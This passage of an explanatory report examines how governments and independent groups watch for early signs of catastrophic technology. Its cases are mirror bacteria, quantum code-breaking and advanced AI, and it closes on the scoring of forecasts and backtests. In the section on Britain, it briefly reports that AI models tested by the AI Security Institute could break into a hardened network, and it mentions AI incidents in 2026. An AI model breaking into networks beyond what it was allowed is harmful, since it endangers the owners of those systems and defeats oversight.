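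These are statements and funding policies rather than laws, and they are less independent of one another than they look. WHO's estimate of at least a decade comes from the *Science* paper. Eleven of that paper's authors advise the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a non-profit that asked the US National Academies to hold a workshop on the subject in September 2025. The fund also provides the secretariat for an international group drafting policy recommendations, and two of the group's four co-chairs signed the paper (Carnegie Endowment's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group*). *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues, 2026), which RAND published in November 2026, gives a range of 10 to 30 years, and one of its authors also signed the *Science* paper.

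This is not improper, since few people know the subject well. But an official who counts each statement as a separate alert will be far too confident.

The British roundtable is a partial check. Two of its participants had signed the paper, yet its notes are noticeably less alarming. They record some agreement that mirror organisms are at least decades away. According to the notes, the mismatch that hides a mirror bacterium from the immune system might also make it less able to cause disease, and some current antibiotics could treat an infection, although nobody could treat a whole ecosystem. Later simulations by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience suggested that few existing antibiotics would work.

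### Studying the danger without lowering the barrier

Experiments that don't require a mirror organism could settle much of this disagreement. Fady first wants to know whether immune systems really fail to recognise mirror molecules, which a laboratory could test on harmless components. If immune systems do recognise them, that would remove a large part of the case for alarm. Adamala and colleagues support such work and research on detection, provided that it produces neither mirror bacteria nor the main components needed to make them.

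Defining the stopping points is harder. A workshop speaker, summarised in the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), called for clear and unambiguous technical milestones at which research would pause while experts weighed the evidence. A precise list would help inspectors, but it would also help anyone trying to build a mirror bacterium. A vague list would reveal less but leave honest researchers unsure when to stop. Another speaker thought it was too early to choose any measures for reducing the risk.

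RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* firmly opposes secrecy. The materials and skills are available in many countries, so hiding the research would not contain it and might convince rivals that a weapons programme was under way. RAND wants the United States to work with China in particular. *A Firebreak for Mirror Life*, in *Issues in Science and Technology*, adds that some people will break whatever rules emerge. In most fields a government can limit the damage afterwards, but with mirror life it might not be able to.

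The best available compromise seems to be sharing openly who is doing what while limiting what is disclosed about methods. This works only while the field is small enough for its members to know one another.

### Science under the Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention is the obvious place for governments to discuss all this together. The treaty bans biological agents that have no justification for peaceful purposes, whatever they are made of, so it already covers a mirror bacterium built as a weapon. It does much less to address one built out of curiosity, the case that worries many of the scientists. One idea from RAND's policy work is to use the convention to ban mirror cells outright.

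The Biological Weapons Convention requires its members to consider new science when they review how the treaty is working, at conferences held roughly every five years. A very small office in Geneva prepares background papers, member states submit their own, and diplomats try to agree on a text. Expert meetings between the conferences have also discussed new technology. But the convention has no inspectorate and no standing scientific panel like the board of 25 scientists that advises the head of the Chemical Weapons Convention's inspectorate.

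In 2022 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention set up a working group to strengthen it and agreed to develop a permanent mechanism for reviewing science and technology. They have argued over whether the mechanism should be a small panel of experts, which could work quickly, or a body open to every member, which would be slower but harder to accuse of bias. In December 2024 they came close to agreement, but decisions need consensus and the talks failed. The group's original deadline, the end of 2025, passed without a deal. The next full review conference is due no later than 2027.

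Three years is not long for arms control, but it is a large part of the decade that, according to the *Science* paper, may be available.

### From 20 million qubits to under 100,000

Cryptographers have a better-defined target. RSA-2048, a very common form of public-key encryption, uses a public number up to 617 digits long, the product of two large primes (Farkas, 2026, *A Quantum Computer Could Crack Major Internet Encryption in Just 3 Days*). Anyone who finds the primes can break the encryption. Ordinary computers can't find them in any reasonable time, but in 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer could.

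Quantum computers store information in *qubits*. Physical qubits are fragile. A good one might fail once in every thousand operations, and breaking RSA-2048 takes billions of operations. Error correction solves this by spreading the information of one dependable *logical* qubit over many physical ones and checking them constantly. In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that an attack on RSA-2048 would need about 6,200 logical qubits. This would require 20 million physical qubits, or roughly 3,200 for each logical one, including the supporting machinery.

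For a key of *n* bits, their construction needs approximately

logical qubits = 3*n* + 0.002*n* log₂ *n*

operations = 0.3*n*³ + 0.0005*n*³ log₂ *n*

where an operation is a Toffoli gate, a logical step that is expensive to perform reliably. With *n* = 2,048, this gives about 6,190 logical qubits and 2.6 billion operations. Doubling the key length would only double the qubits and multiply the operations by eight. So longer keys would not protect anyone for long, and the replacement has to use different mathematics.

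The estimates have fallen quickly since then. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers* (Gidney, 2025) lowered the requirement to under one million physical qubits, and several teams lowered it further in 2026.

*The Pinnacle Architecture* (2026) used more compact error-correcting codes, which need connections between qubits that are not neighbours. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Londe, 2026) used qubits in which one of the two main kinds of error is extremely rare. *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues* (2026) cut the number of operations to just under a billion.

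| Estimate | Physical qubits | Time to break one key |
|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | 20 million | 8 hours |
| Gidney, May 2025 | Under 1 million | Under a week |
| *The Pinnacle Architecture*, February 2026 | Under 100,000 | About a month |
| *The Pinnacle Architecture*, larger version | 400,000 | 1 day |
| Londe, October 2026 | About 23,000 | 3.14 days |
| *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues*, November 2026, on Gidney's hardware model | 1 million | 2.66 days |
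| *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues*, on cat qubits | 51,703 | 13.5 hours |

The rows assume different hardware, so they don't show steady progress toward building one machine. The figure of 23,000 assumes that a cat qubit suffers the rarer kind of error about once a century. If it happens about once an hour, the estimate rises to 45,000. Gidney's estimate assumes that every qubit on the chip works, but Ivezic (2026) points out in *Qubit Yield Is Missing From Headline CRQC Estimates* that real chips have defects. On trapped ions, a slower type of hardware, a machine with a million qubits might take up to three months even with a tenth of the usual error rate. An analyst who tracks only the number of qubits will therefore misjudge how close the danger is, so the indicator list should also include error rates, speed and the number of working logical qubits.

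The list should also include an earlier event that would give clear warning of the feared one. The cat-qubit paper proposes a suitable benchmark, a smaller code-breaking problem that would take about 6,700 qubits and 21 minutes to solve. The paper also estimates that a machine with at most 30,000 cat qubits could break the elliptic-curve encryption used by Bitcoin in an hour, so RSA may not be the first major encryption system to be broken.

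### Why a paper can matter as much as a machine

Gidney assumed essentially the same hardware in 2025 as he and Ekerå had in 2019, so the twentyfold fall in the number of qubits required came entirely from better algorithms and error correction. If the largest quantum computers double in size every two years, a twentyfold cut equals log₂ 20, or about 4.3, doublings, which brings the feared date forward by nearly nine years.

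Not every new paper has that effect. On a million-qubit machine, the November 2026 improvement shortens the attack from 3.10 days to 2.66, which would hardly change a government's plans. But such work is getting easier. *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis* (2026) used language models to search for more efficient circuits, and *Building Shor's Algorithm in Lean* (2026) set out attacks on two common kinds of encryption in a form a computer can check. Checked proofs remove one source of doubt about the estimates, leaving analysts to argue mainly about the hardware.

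Headlines about factoring records on ordinary computers can make RSA-2048 seem closer to being broken than it is. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that an Anthropic researcher used Claude and idle graphics chips to factor RSA-896 in September 2026, the second record in 16 days. By the usual formula for the best known classical method, factoring RSA-2048 would take tens of billions of times more work. The record should worry anyone still using very short keys, but it barely changes the estimate for RSA-2048. A better classical method would change that estimate a great deal, and someone counting only qubits would miss it.

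This monitoring depends on researchers continuing to publish. Late in 2025 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson warned that people who make detailed estimates of what it would take to break real encryption would at some point stop publishing them, and might already have stopped. Papers have continued to appear in 2026, but somebody could still be withholding a better result, as Frisch and Peierls effectively did in 1940.

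### Surveys and cyber agencies

Analysts can use resource estimates to work out how big a machine has to be, but not when anyone will build it. To judge the timing, many officials use an annual survey by the Global Risk Institute in Canada, which asks a few dozen specialists how likely it is that someone will build a quantum computer able to break RSA-2048 within 24 hours. The specialists choose from ranges of probability, so the institute reports a low and a high average. For a machine within ten years, those averages were 19 and 34 percent in 2024, and 28 and 49 percent in 2025.

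Such a jump deserves attention, but the panel is small and changes somewhat from year to year, and its members read the same papers. The 24-hour limit also matters more than it used to. A machine that needed three days would not count, though it would be very useful to an intelligence agency with one valuable key to break.

Germany's cyber agency, the BSI, commissions a regularly updated study that rates each type of quantum hardware by its progress from basic working qubits, through error correction, to complete algorithms. In December 2024, Google announced that its 105-qubit Willow chip had made errors rarer by using more physical qubits for each logical qubit. This was an important step because adding qubits below a certain quality makes errors more common. Crossing that threshold was better evidence about the prospects for a large machine than another few hundred poor qubits would have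 been.

For its most sensitive systems, the BSI works on the assumption that a code-breaking quantum computer will exist in the early 2030s. It says this is a benchmark for managing risk, not a forecast.

### Replacing encryption before anyone can break it

Governments began to prepare for quantum computers when the danger looked very remote. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked cryptographers for quantum-resistant replacements in December 2016, when a well-known estimate put the number of physical qubits needed to break RSA-2048 at about a billion. Researchers spent years attacking the candidates, and in 2022 they broke one, SIKE, in about an hour on an ordinary computer, after it had survived several rounds of the competition. NIST published its first three finished standards in August 2024. A government that had waited for a clear warning might have had to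 adopt something like SIKE in a hurry.

The reason for starting early comes down to an inequality that the mathematician Michele Mosca popularised. Let *x* be the number of years that information has to stay secret, *y* the years needed to replace the encryption, and *z* the years until a code-breaking machine exists. There is a problem if

*x* + *y* > *z*

because an adversary can record encrypted messages now and read them later. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre announced in March 2025 that organisations should finish replacing their encryption by 2035, so *y* is about ten years. For medical records that must stay private for 15 years, *x* + *y* is 25, and those records are safe only if nobody has the machine before 2050. Few of the surveyed experts would bet on that. The 2035 deadline is therefore already too late for some secrets, provided that somebody has bothered to record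 them.

Britain also set earlier targets, asking organisations to complete their plans by 2028 and their most urgent replacements by 2031. NIST proposed in 2024 to discourage RSA-2048 after 2030 and forbid it after 2035. Australia's cyber agency told organisations to stop using such encryption by the end of 2030. To set these dates, officials had to agree only that replacement would be slow and that a quantum computer able to break this encryption might arrive while their secrets still needed protection. They didn't have to agree on when it would arrive.

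The cost of a false alarm is tolerable too. If no such machine ever appears, governments and companies will have spent a lot of money on encryption that still works, and many would have had to update old systems anyway.

### How the two fields compare

| | Mirror bacteria | Code-breaking quantum computer |
|---|---|---|
| Measurability | Milestones, with no agreed scale | Qubits, error rates and published requirements |
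| Community | A small number of laboratories | Large companies, start-ups, universities and national programmes |
| Openness | Mostly open so far | Open in many places, but a state could hide its best machine |
| Signs that it has happened | Current surveillance would miss the organism | Secret decryption may leave no trace |
| Response | Prevention, with no adequate countermeasure | Replacement standards, available since 2024 |

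The quantum estimates are far more precise, but a cyber agency whose estimate was wrong by ten years in either direction would still advise replacing the encryption soon. Monitoring helps the agency decide which systems to replace first and whether to bring a deadline forward.

Monitoring matters much more for mirror bacteria, because prevention depends on somebody noticing an attempt before it succeeds, and there is no fallback if nobody does. The small research community helps, because one determined group of scientists could reach most of the relevant laboratories and persuade several funders within about a year. That advantage will fade if the techniques become cheaper and spread to people who have not signed any commitment.

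Sana Zakaria of RAND Europe told Ireland that many of the people she consults think it is too early to act. She asked what signs would show them that it was time, and whose job it was to look for those signs. Scientists have started to identify such signs, but nobody has clearly taken on the question of who should look for them.

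## Who does the monitoring, and how is it organised?

In most countries, nobody has the whole job of looking for early signs of catastrophe. Several American intelligence agencies follow foreign science, each mainly for its own purposes, and a danger that begins in an American laboratory may be outside all of their remits. In Britain, the chief scientific adviser's office does much of the broad scanning. China runs a state network of institutes that read foreign research, mostly to help the country catch up.

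*Building capacity in technology horizon scanning*, a working paper from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, draws on 129 scanning exercises from 2020 to 2025. They range from single government units to international initiatives, and some use AI to sort the material. The key technologies it identifies include advanced materials, quantum technologies and bioengineering, which most ministers will already know about. It also reports that early signals are hard to interpret and that scanners need robust standards. Without such standards, it is difficult to tell which kind of organisation picks up more early signals.

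### Choices that every system faces

A central office can combine clues that mean little separately. An office with access to the air force's dust samples would probably not have kept predicting that the first Soviet bomb would come in 1953 after that bomb had already exploded. But analysts spread across agencies work closer to the people who use their findings, and one office may catch what another has missed.

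Suppose an office notices 60 percent of real dangers and raises a false alarm in 5 percent of harmless cases. Two such offices, working independently, would both miss 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 percent, of the dangers, so together they would notice 84 percent. They would also raise a false alarm in almost 10 percent of harmless cases. If the government acted only when both offices agreed, false alarms would fall to 0.25 percent, but it would respond to only 36 percent of the dangers. If the second office just repeats the first one's reports, the government pays for two offices but gets the same detection and false-alarm rates as with one.

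Secret monitoring lets analysts use information from spies and intercepted communications, but it leaves fewer people able to judge whether a finding makes sense, as happened in Moscow with the Maud Report, Britain's 1941 study of the atomic bomb. Open monitoring lets outsiders correct mistakes, but it can also help people who might cause harm. For example, a published list of precise milestones towards mirror bacteria could help someone trying to make them.

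Specialists can tell a real advance from an exaggerated claim, but may know only one field. Generalists are more likely to notice when two fields are combining, but they need someone to tell them whether the combination would work. Governments can hire specialists permanently or bring them in temporarily. Permanent staff can see secret material and remember which earlier warnings were wrong. Outside experts usually know more about the latest work, but they may have a stake in the answer, and in a small field they may all know one another.

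A warning also has to reach somebody who can act on it. A general can respond to a foreign weapon, but a risky experiment at a university is the responsibility of whoever funds or licenses the laboratory, and that official may not have a security clearance.

### The American agencies

The United States has 18 intelligence agencies, which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) is supposed to coordinate. One of the main organisations that watch for dangerous technology is in the Commerce Department and is not an intelligence agency.

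| Organisation | Relevant work |
|---|---|
| ODNI | Joint assessments by its National Intelligence Council, and coordination of the other agencies |
| Central Intelligence Agency | Foreign weapons and technology, with a mission centre covering technology since 2021 |
| Defense Intelligence Agency | Foreign military science, and disease and biological threats through its medical intelligence centre |
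| National Security Agency | Intercepted communications, and threats to AI systems through its AI Security Center |
| Department of Energy | Foreign nuclear work, with help from laboratories such as Livermore |
| Air Force Technical Applications Center | Nuclear explosions, a job it inherited from the office that detected the 1949 Soviet test |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (Commerce) | Tests of American and foreign AI models |

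The National Academies' *Improving the Intelligence Community's Leveraging of the Full Science and Technology Ecosystem* (2022) found that the US intelligence community was poorly organised for following science. At the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the director of science and technology worked on improving America's own capabilities, while two smaller offices dealt with foreign capabilities and reported to a different deputy. Both sides needed to know what scientists around the world were doing, but the split made it hard for anyone to build a complete picture.

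The agencies had a similar problem sharing information with one another. Each ran its science programme to serve its own missions and restricted access to sensitive results, so other agencies might never learn of a breakthrough. A committee brought the science managers together, but some of them told the National Academies that its meetings only "skim the surface". Only the top managers attended, so specialists in different agencies did not get to know each other through it. ODNI's director of science and technology could coordinate the agencies but not really lead them.

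Background checks could delay a new employee's start by many months or even years, and the pay was often far below what companies offered. People who accepted certain clearances had to submit their writing for government review for the rest of their lives, which is a lot to ask of an academic taking a temporary post. Office equipment was also a problem, because security staff have to remove the Bluetooth and Wi-Fi from new machines before they can enter a secure building.

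The National Academies recommended that the agencies build networks of outside scientists to keep them informed about open research. Their committee relied on interviews, workshops and its members' own experience. It did not count the advances that the agencies had missed, so its findings are better evidence that the agencies were awkwardly organised than of how much they missed as a result. A task force at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, had made many similar recommendations the year before.

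The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) notes that new staff now get their security clearances faster. But the committee shares congressional auditors' concern that ODNI does not properly check the clearance data it collects from agencies, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

### The end of the Strategic Futures Group

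In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, announced a large reorganisation of her office (ODNI). She abolished the Strategic Futures Group, which produced a long-range forecast called *Global Trends* every four years. She also moved the core work of the National Counterproliferation and Biosecurity Center into other parts of ODNI, including the National Intelligence Council.

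ODNI's *Fact Sheet* gives the government's reasons. It accuses the Strategic Futures Group of neglecting its purpose and pushing a partisan agenda. Gabbard's team had reviewed a draft of the 2025 *Global Trends* report and concluded that it broke professional standards of analysis and promoted an agenda contrary to the president's national security priorities. ODNI says the biosecurity centre was redundant because the National Intelligence Council already monitored the spread of weapons of mass destruction.

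Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, welcomed the cuts as a return to the small office that Congress had intended. Mark Warner, the committee's senior Democrat, agreed that ODNI needed reform. But he accused Gabbard of politicising intelligence herself and said he had no confidence in her to carry the reform out.

Outsiders can't judge the complaint about bad analysis without seeing the draft. The complaint about the president's priorities is weaker, because a 20-year forecast should sometimes conflict with what the current government wants, or there would be little point in writing it. If one draft was poor, ODNI could have replaced it or its writers and continued the forecasting work.

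The redundancy argument covers only half of the biosecurity centre's work. The council's work on weapons overlaps with counterproliferation. ODNI gave a different reason for the other half, which the centre had taken on during the Covid pandemic, saying that acting on global health problems was outside its core mission. That may be true, but somebody still has to watch for those problems.

The merger could have helped, since the National Academies had complained about too many separate offices. Whether it did depends on how many biology specialists ODNI kept. Officials who briefed reporters gave no figure for the centre but expected all of ODNI to shrink from nearly 2,000 people to about 1,300, according to Axios' *Tulsi Gabbard green-lights plans to slash ODNI staff*. ODNI put the saving from the centre at about $29 million a year, roughly 4 percent of the $700 million it promised overall.

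Gabbard also told IARPA, the research agency behind the FUSE programme, to focus on near-term problems instead of long-term ideas that might never prove relevant. FUSE was planned to run for five years, so a similar project would probably be harder to start under that instruction.

### A committee on future AI

Four months later, Congress ordered a new foresight body, this time at the Pentagon. Section 1535 of the fiscal 2026 National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets American defence policy, required the secretary of defence to establish an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) reproduces the text.

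The deputy secretary of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead the committee. Most of the other named members are the deputy heads of the armed services and the Pentagon's under secretaries. The committee must meet at least every three months. Its task is to forecast progress towards artificial general intelligence, assess what rivals are doing, and plan how the Pentagon should adopt and control very advanced AI, including how people could override it.

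These members are senior enough to act on a warning, but they have other demanding jobs, and the law gives the committee no staff of its own. The law also reserves no seats for civilian departments such as Commerce or Energy, although a dangerous AI system might well come from a private American company.

The committee has to both promote AI and consider its risks. *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Kraus, 2026) points out that this could be awkward in a department whose AI strategy holds that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Kraus also notes that the final law does not define artificial general intelligence. An earlier version defined it as AI that could match or exceed human intelligence in most cognitive tasks. That definition was vague, but it would have given the committee something to test a forecast against.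 Without one, members could disagree about whether artificial general intelligence has already arrived.

The final section combines proposals from the House and the Senate. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which says it helped shape both, argues that the committee will help the United States prepare for such systems before they exist. The deputy secretary must report the committee's findings to Congress by 31 January 2027 and publish the unclassified part, which will be the first public test of that claim. The committee's mandate expires at the end of 2027, before most of its forecasts can be checked.

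Section 6623 of the same law requires a strategy for coordinating intelligence on critical and emerging technologies and sharing it beyond the intelligence agencies, with departments that handle matters such as regulation, research, public health and export controls. These are often the departments that could act on a risky experiment. For the strategy to help officials who lack the clearance to read a warning, agencies would also have to write more reports at a lower level of secrecy.

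### The proposed monitoring cell

In June 2026 Pat Harrigan, a Republican congressman from North Carolina, proposed more permanent monitoring. His *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* would have the Pentagon's chief AI officer set up an analytical cell to continuously watch the AI programmes of China and other adversaries. The cell would get secret reports from the CIA and other agencies, assess rival military AI at least once a year, and keep a classified database of Chinese programmes, covering each one's leading people, suppliers and the date by which it might succeed.

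Harrigan's amendment also addresses some weaknesses the National Academies found. The cell would need experts on China's military, on AI and on intelligence. At least half the technical staff on the wider programme would need graduate training in AI or a related field, or equivalent experience. Those staff could spend 90 days or more at a leading AI company to keep their knowledge current. The Pentagon would define levels of artificial general intelligence by what a system can do in areas such as cyber attack, biological weapons and AI research. Intelligence agencies could then use those levels to decide what to collect.

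The House adopted Harrigan's amendment by voice vote in a package with dozens of others, according to the House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800*, and passed the defence bill on 22 July 2026. But the provision for the cell was not yet law in early December, and it may never be. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released negotiated text on 8 December and the House released a version the same day, but the two versions still differed, according to Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026).

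Harrigan wrote his amendment for the part of the bill on research programmes. That part of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) has no section on such a cell. This suggests that negotiators dropped the cell but does not prove it, because they sometimes move a provision elsewhere or keep only some of it.

Even if the cell survives, the Pentagon may have trouble staffing it. The office it chose in 2022 to oversee the responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). The cell would look only at adversaries, but the most worrying AI incidents of summer 2026 involved American models, and British testers and the companies themselves disclosed them.

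### The 2027 intelligence bills

The House's December text also contains an intelligence authorisation act for fiscal 2027, which sets rules and budgets for the agencies. Both intelligence committees wrote their own versions earlier in the year, but neither had become law by 8 December.

The Senate version, which the committee approved by 14 votes to 3 in May, gives the National Security Agency's AI Security Center several new jobs. The centre would run a three-year trial of sharing intelligence about threats with leading AI developers. Both sides could gain from the exchange, because a company may not know that a foreign government is trying to steal its model, and an agency may not know what the model can do. The centre would also give outside researchers a place to test AI models before release.

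Another section would require the director of national intelligence to assess the risks at least 90 days before the Commerce Department licenses an export of AI technology. The Senate Intelligence Committee wrote that it knew of no formal process that ensured the president and Congress saw such an assessment in time. Analysts would then write for a particular decision with a set date, which should make their assessments harder for officials to ignore. The requirement could also overwhelm the analysts if Commerce issues many licences.

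The bill would also restore some attention to biology by requiring the director to identify which agencies need intelligence on foreign biological threats and make sure they get it. A separate task force would coordinate indications and warning of a Chinese attack on Taiwan. Such an attack is a much better-defined event than a dangerous scientific advance, and so far it is the only one of the two for which senators have proposed a dedicated warning group.

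A less noticed section of the bill would limit the legal meaning of "national intelligence" to foreign threats. Cotton and four Republican colleagues say this is meant to stop intelligence agencies from investigating Americans with no foreign connection. This is a sensible limit on spying, but it means another part of government has to watch American laboratories and companies for catastrophic risks, and the bill does not specify which.

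The House version of the intelligence bill would create a chief AI officer for all the intelligence agencies. It would also make the agencies tell Congress how much money and how many people they devote to open-source intelligence, according to Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill*. The House also included major open-source reforms in the previous year's bill, but they did not make it into the final law. The House Intelligence Committee also wants agencies to consider open sources when they decide what to collect, which could keep them from using spies to get information that is already in a journal.

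The White House has meanwhile given the intelligence director a part in domestic AI policy. In autumn 2026 it launched a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to carry out a voluntary accord with six AI developers. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that, under the plan, the current director, Jay Clayton, may allow industry leaders to set up their own body for safety and security standards. The director's office could therefore end up approving the body that sets standards for American companies, even though Congress may limit the office to foreign threats.

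### Britain, Europe and Canada

Britain's Government Office for Science supports the government's chief scientific adviser, who advises the prime minister and cabinet. Most large departments have their own chief scientific adviser, which gives the office a network for collecting questions and passing on answers. Its rapid technology assessments are short briefings that explain to non-specialist officials how a single technology works, how mature it is, and what opportunities and problems it might bring.

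This is a cheap way to get a decent answer quickly. The office doesn't need to employ an expert on mirror bacteria, for example, because it can invite several to a roundtable. But somebody has to choose the subject first, and a short briefing soon goes out of date. The office also has no power to enter a laboratory or demand a company's records.

Britain's AI Security Institute employs its own technical staff and tests AI models directly. Through these tests, it found that models could break into a hardened network. Such testing costs far more than a round of interviews, so a government can afford it for only a few subjects.

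The European Commission has a large in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre, with laboratories in several countries. Its staff have built software that searches papers, patents and EU research grants for small, fast-growing topics, and have published lists of these topics as "weak signals". They also run workshops where officials from different EU institutions discuss what a sign might mean. With the World Health Organization, the centre helped develop a system that searches online news and other public sources for disease outbreaks.

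The centre serves the Commission's policy departments and publishes much of its work. Its scientists can combine text searches with laboratory knowledge, which few foresight offices can do. They can't order intelligence officers to follow up a lead, because the member states are responsible for intelligence collection.

Canada divides the work according to who will use the results. Defence Research and Development Canada, the defence department's science agency, looks for technologies that could help or threaten the armed forces. It studied early-detection methods with the National Research Council, the civilian agency whose specialists analyse publications. Sharing specialists this way means a small country can avoid duplicating expensive skills. A separate government office, Policy Horizons Canada, does broad foresight. In 2024 it published a report on 35 possible disruptions and asked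 people to judge how likely each was, how soon it might come, and how much it would matter.

### China's science-reading system

In China, reading foreign science is a profession. The Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China, founded in 1956, is at the centre of a network that includes institutes attached to provinces, ministries, the Academy of Sciences and the military. By the mid-1980s the network employed tens of thousands of people. Its staff collect foreign papers, patents, standards and conference proceedings, then translate and summarise them for officials, engineers and companies.

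William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang of Georgetown's CSET argued in 2021 that China turns to open sources first for intelligence, whereas American agencies use them mainly to support secret reporting. They proposed that the United States set up a national centre for analysing foreign science. The size of the Chinese effort does not show how well it gives warning, because the system exists mostly to find things worth copying. An analyst looking for useful methods might notice a new way to alter a virus very soon after it appears, but report it as an opportunity rather than a danger.

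The network's great strength is the feedback it gets from its customers. An engineer who needs a particular foreign method can tell at once whether a summary is useful, and can ask for a better one. People who scan for catastrophes rarely get such quick feedback, because almost everything they warn about never happens or has not happened yet.

| System | Who does the work | How open it is | Main readers |
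|---|---|---|---|
| American intelligence agencies | Mostly cleared staff in separate agencies | Mostly secret | President, Congress, military |
| Government Office for Science | Small staff and invited experts | Often published | Ministers and departments |
| Joint Research Centre | In-house scientists | Mostly published | European Commission |
| Defence Research and Development Canada | Defence scientists, with civilian help | Mixed | Armed forces |
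| China's information institutes | Large professional staff | Open sources, with restricted reports | Officials, industry, military |
| Sentinel | Small team of forecasters | Published | Anyone |

### Groups outside government

Sentinel, led by the forecaster Nuño Sempere, is a small independent group that looks for early signs of global catastrophe. It uses software to filter a large amount of news, and experienced forecasters judge what is left. It publishes a weekly summary on subjects such as war, disease and AI, often with the forecasters' probabilities for what might happen next.

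A group like this can do several things that an intelligence agency finds difficult. It can hire someone without a background check and publish a concern the day it arises. It can also discuss American companies, laboratories and presidential decisions in one document, with no rule requiring foreign involvement. Because it publishes its probabilities, readers can see when it changes its mind and eventually count how often it was right. An agency may record its forecasts just as carefully, but outsiders can seldom check them.

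Forecasters outside government read many of the same newspapers, reports and social media posts, so warnings from three such groups may be no stronger evidence than a warning from one. Small groups also depend on donors, so their monitoring can stop for reasons unrelated to the danger.

Government agencies can collect information that isn't public. Sentinel can notice that a laboratory has gone quiet, but it can't intercept the director's messages, offer asylum to one of the scientists, or fly air filters along a border. Governments can also require a company to hand over information, although the access Anthropic voluntarily gave METR shows that outsiders sometimes see more than officials have a legal right to see.

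Intelligence agencies and outside forecasting groups could help each other with little effort. Agencies could read the public forecasts and investigate the few that their secret sources might settle. Helping the outside groups is harder, because an agency usually can't tell them why they are wrong. The Senate Intelligence Committee suggests faster clearances, or one-time access to particular secrets, for leading AI companies and researchers. Offering the same to a few independent forecasters would let them correct an agency's analysis, though they might then have to keep what they learned secret.

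## How is the monitoring tested, and how accurate has it been?

Most intelligence agencies don't know how accurate their forecasts are because they don't score them. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, call this remarkable, since researchers in Canada scored their own government's forecasts for about a decade and found them very accurate. Other researchers have checked old technology forecasts or run public forecasting tournaments, with mixed results. None of the main studies measured how well anyone warns of a catastrophe.

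### What a fair test needs

If an office warned that scientists will build a living cell from non-living parts "in the coming years", nobody could show that the warning was wrong. A testable version would give a 70 percent chance that, by the end of 2030, two laboratories will report such a cell growing and dividing. The office would also have to record the forecast somewhere it can't edit later, and name the person who will judge the outcome.

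The forecasts also need to be compared with simple rules. One rule is to always predict no change, which can look impressive because most things change little in a year. Another is to extend the current trend. If an office's forecasts are no more accurate than the extended trend, its analysts aren't adding much.

An office's own list of forecasts won't include the events it failed to foresee, so someone else has to compile a list of what happened to compare it with. A correct warning must also come early enough to act on. If replacing a country's encryption takes ten years, a correct forecast made one year before the first code-breaking machine should count as a miss.

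For forecasts with probabilities, a common measure is the *Brier score*:

Brier score = average of (*f* − *o*)²

Here *f* is the forecast probability, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A 90 percent forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25.

### How the answer leaks into a backtest

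Researchers use backtests to check a method without waiting ten years for the results. They take the records available on some past date, make forecasts from them, and compare the forecasts with what happened next. The main danger is *leakage*, which happens when information from after that date gets into the test.

Klavans, Boyack and Murdick (2020), in *A novel approach to predicting exceptional growth in research*, backtested a method for predicting which research topics would grow exceptionally over the next three years. They used citations to sort tens of millions of papers into about 100,000 topics, and counted a topic's growth as exceptional if its share of the world's papers rose by more than 8 percent a year from its previous peak. The method scores each topic by how recently it peaked, how new its papers are, whether those papers have begun to cite newer work, and how many appear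 in leading journals.

Murdick had managed FUSE, and the team used the standard that programme had eventually borrowed from storm forecasting:

critical success index = hits ÷ (hits + false alarms + misses)

By their account, a good forecaster who predicts major storms three days ahead is right one time in three and predicts half of the storms that occur. That gives an index of 25 percent.

For topics with at least 20 papers a year, forecasts from 2014 beat this standard in six of nine fields. In computing, the method flagged about 260 topics, 111 of which grew exceptionally, and missed another 61 that did, for an index of 35 percent. In infectious disease, it flagged 29 topics, nine of which grew exceptionally, and missed another twelve, for an index of 22 percent. This was still much better than chance, because only about 2 percent of infectious-disease topics grew that fast.

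Klavans and colleagues published counts for 2013 that allow their method to be compared with a simpler one, though they didn't make the comparison themselves. Flagging every topic whose share of the world's papers was at its highest yet would have caught 82 percent of the fast growers but raised more than 4,400 false alarms, for an index of 17 percent. The full method scored above 25 percent that year, so the extra work was worthwhile.

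Information from the future got into this backtest in several ways. The team made one map of science from papers up to 2012 and another from papers up to 2018. On the second map, even the 2014 forecasts rely on topics whose boundaries depend partly on later citations. Databases also add some papers well after they are published. The first map originally included 2.17 million papers from 2012, and later additions brought the number to 2.42 million, so a backtest on the completed database uses 11 percent more papers from that year than an analyst had at the time.

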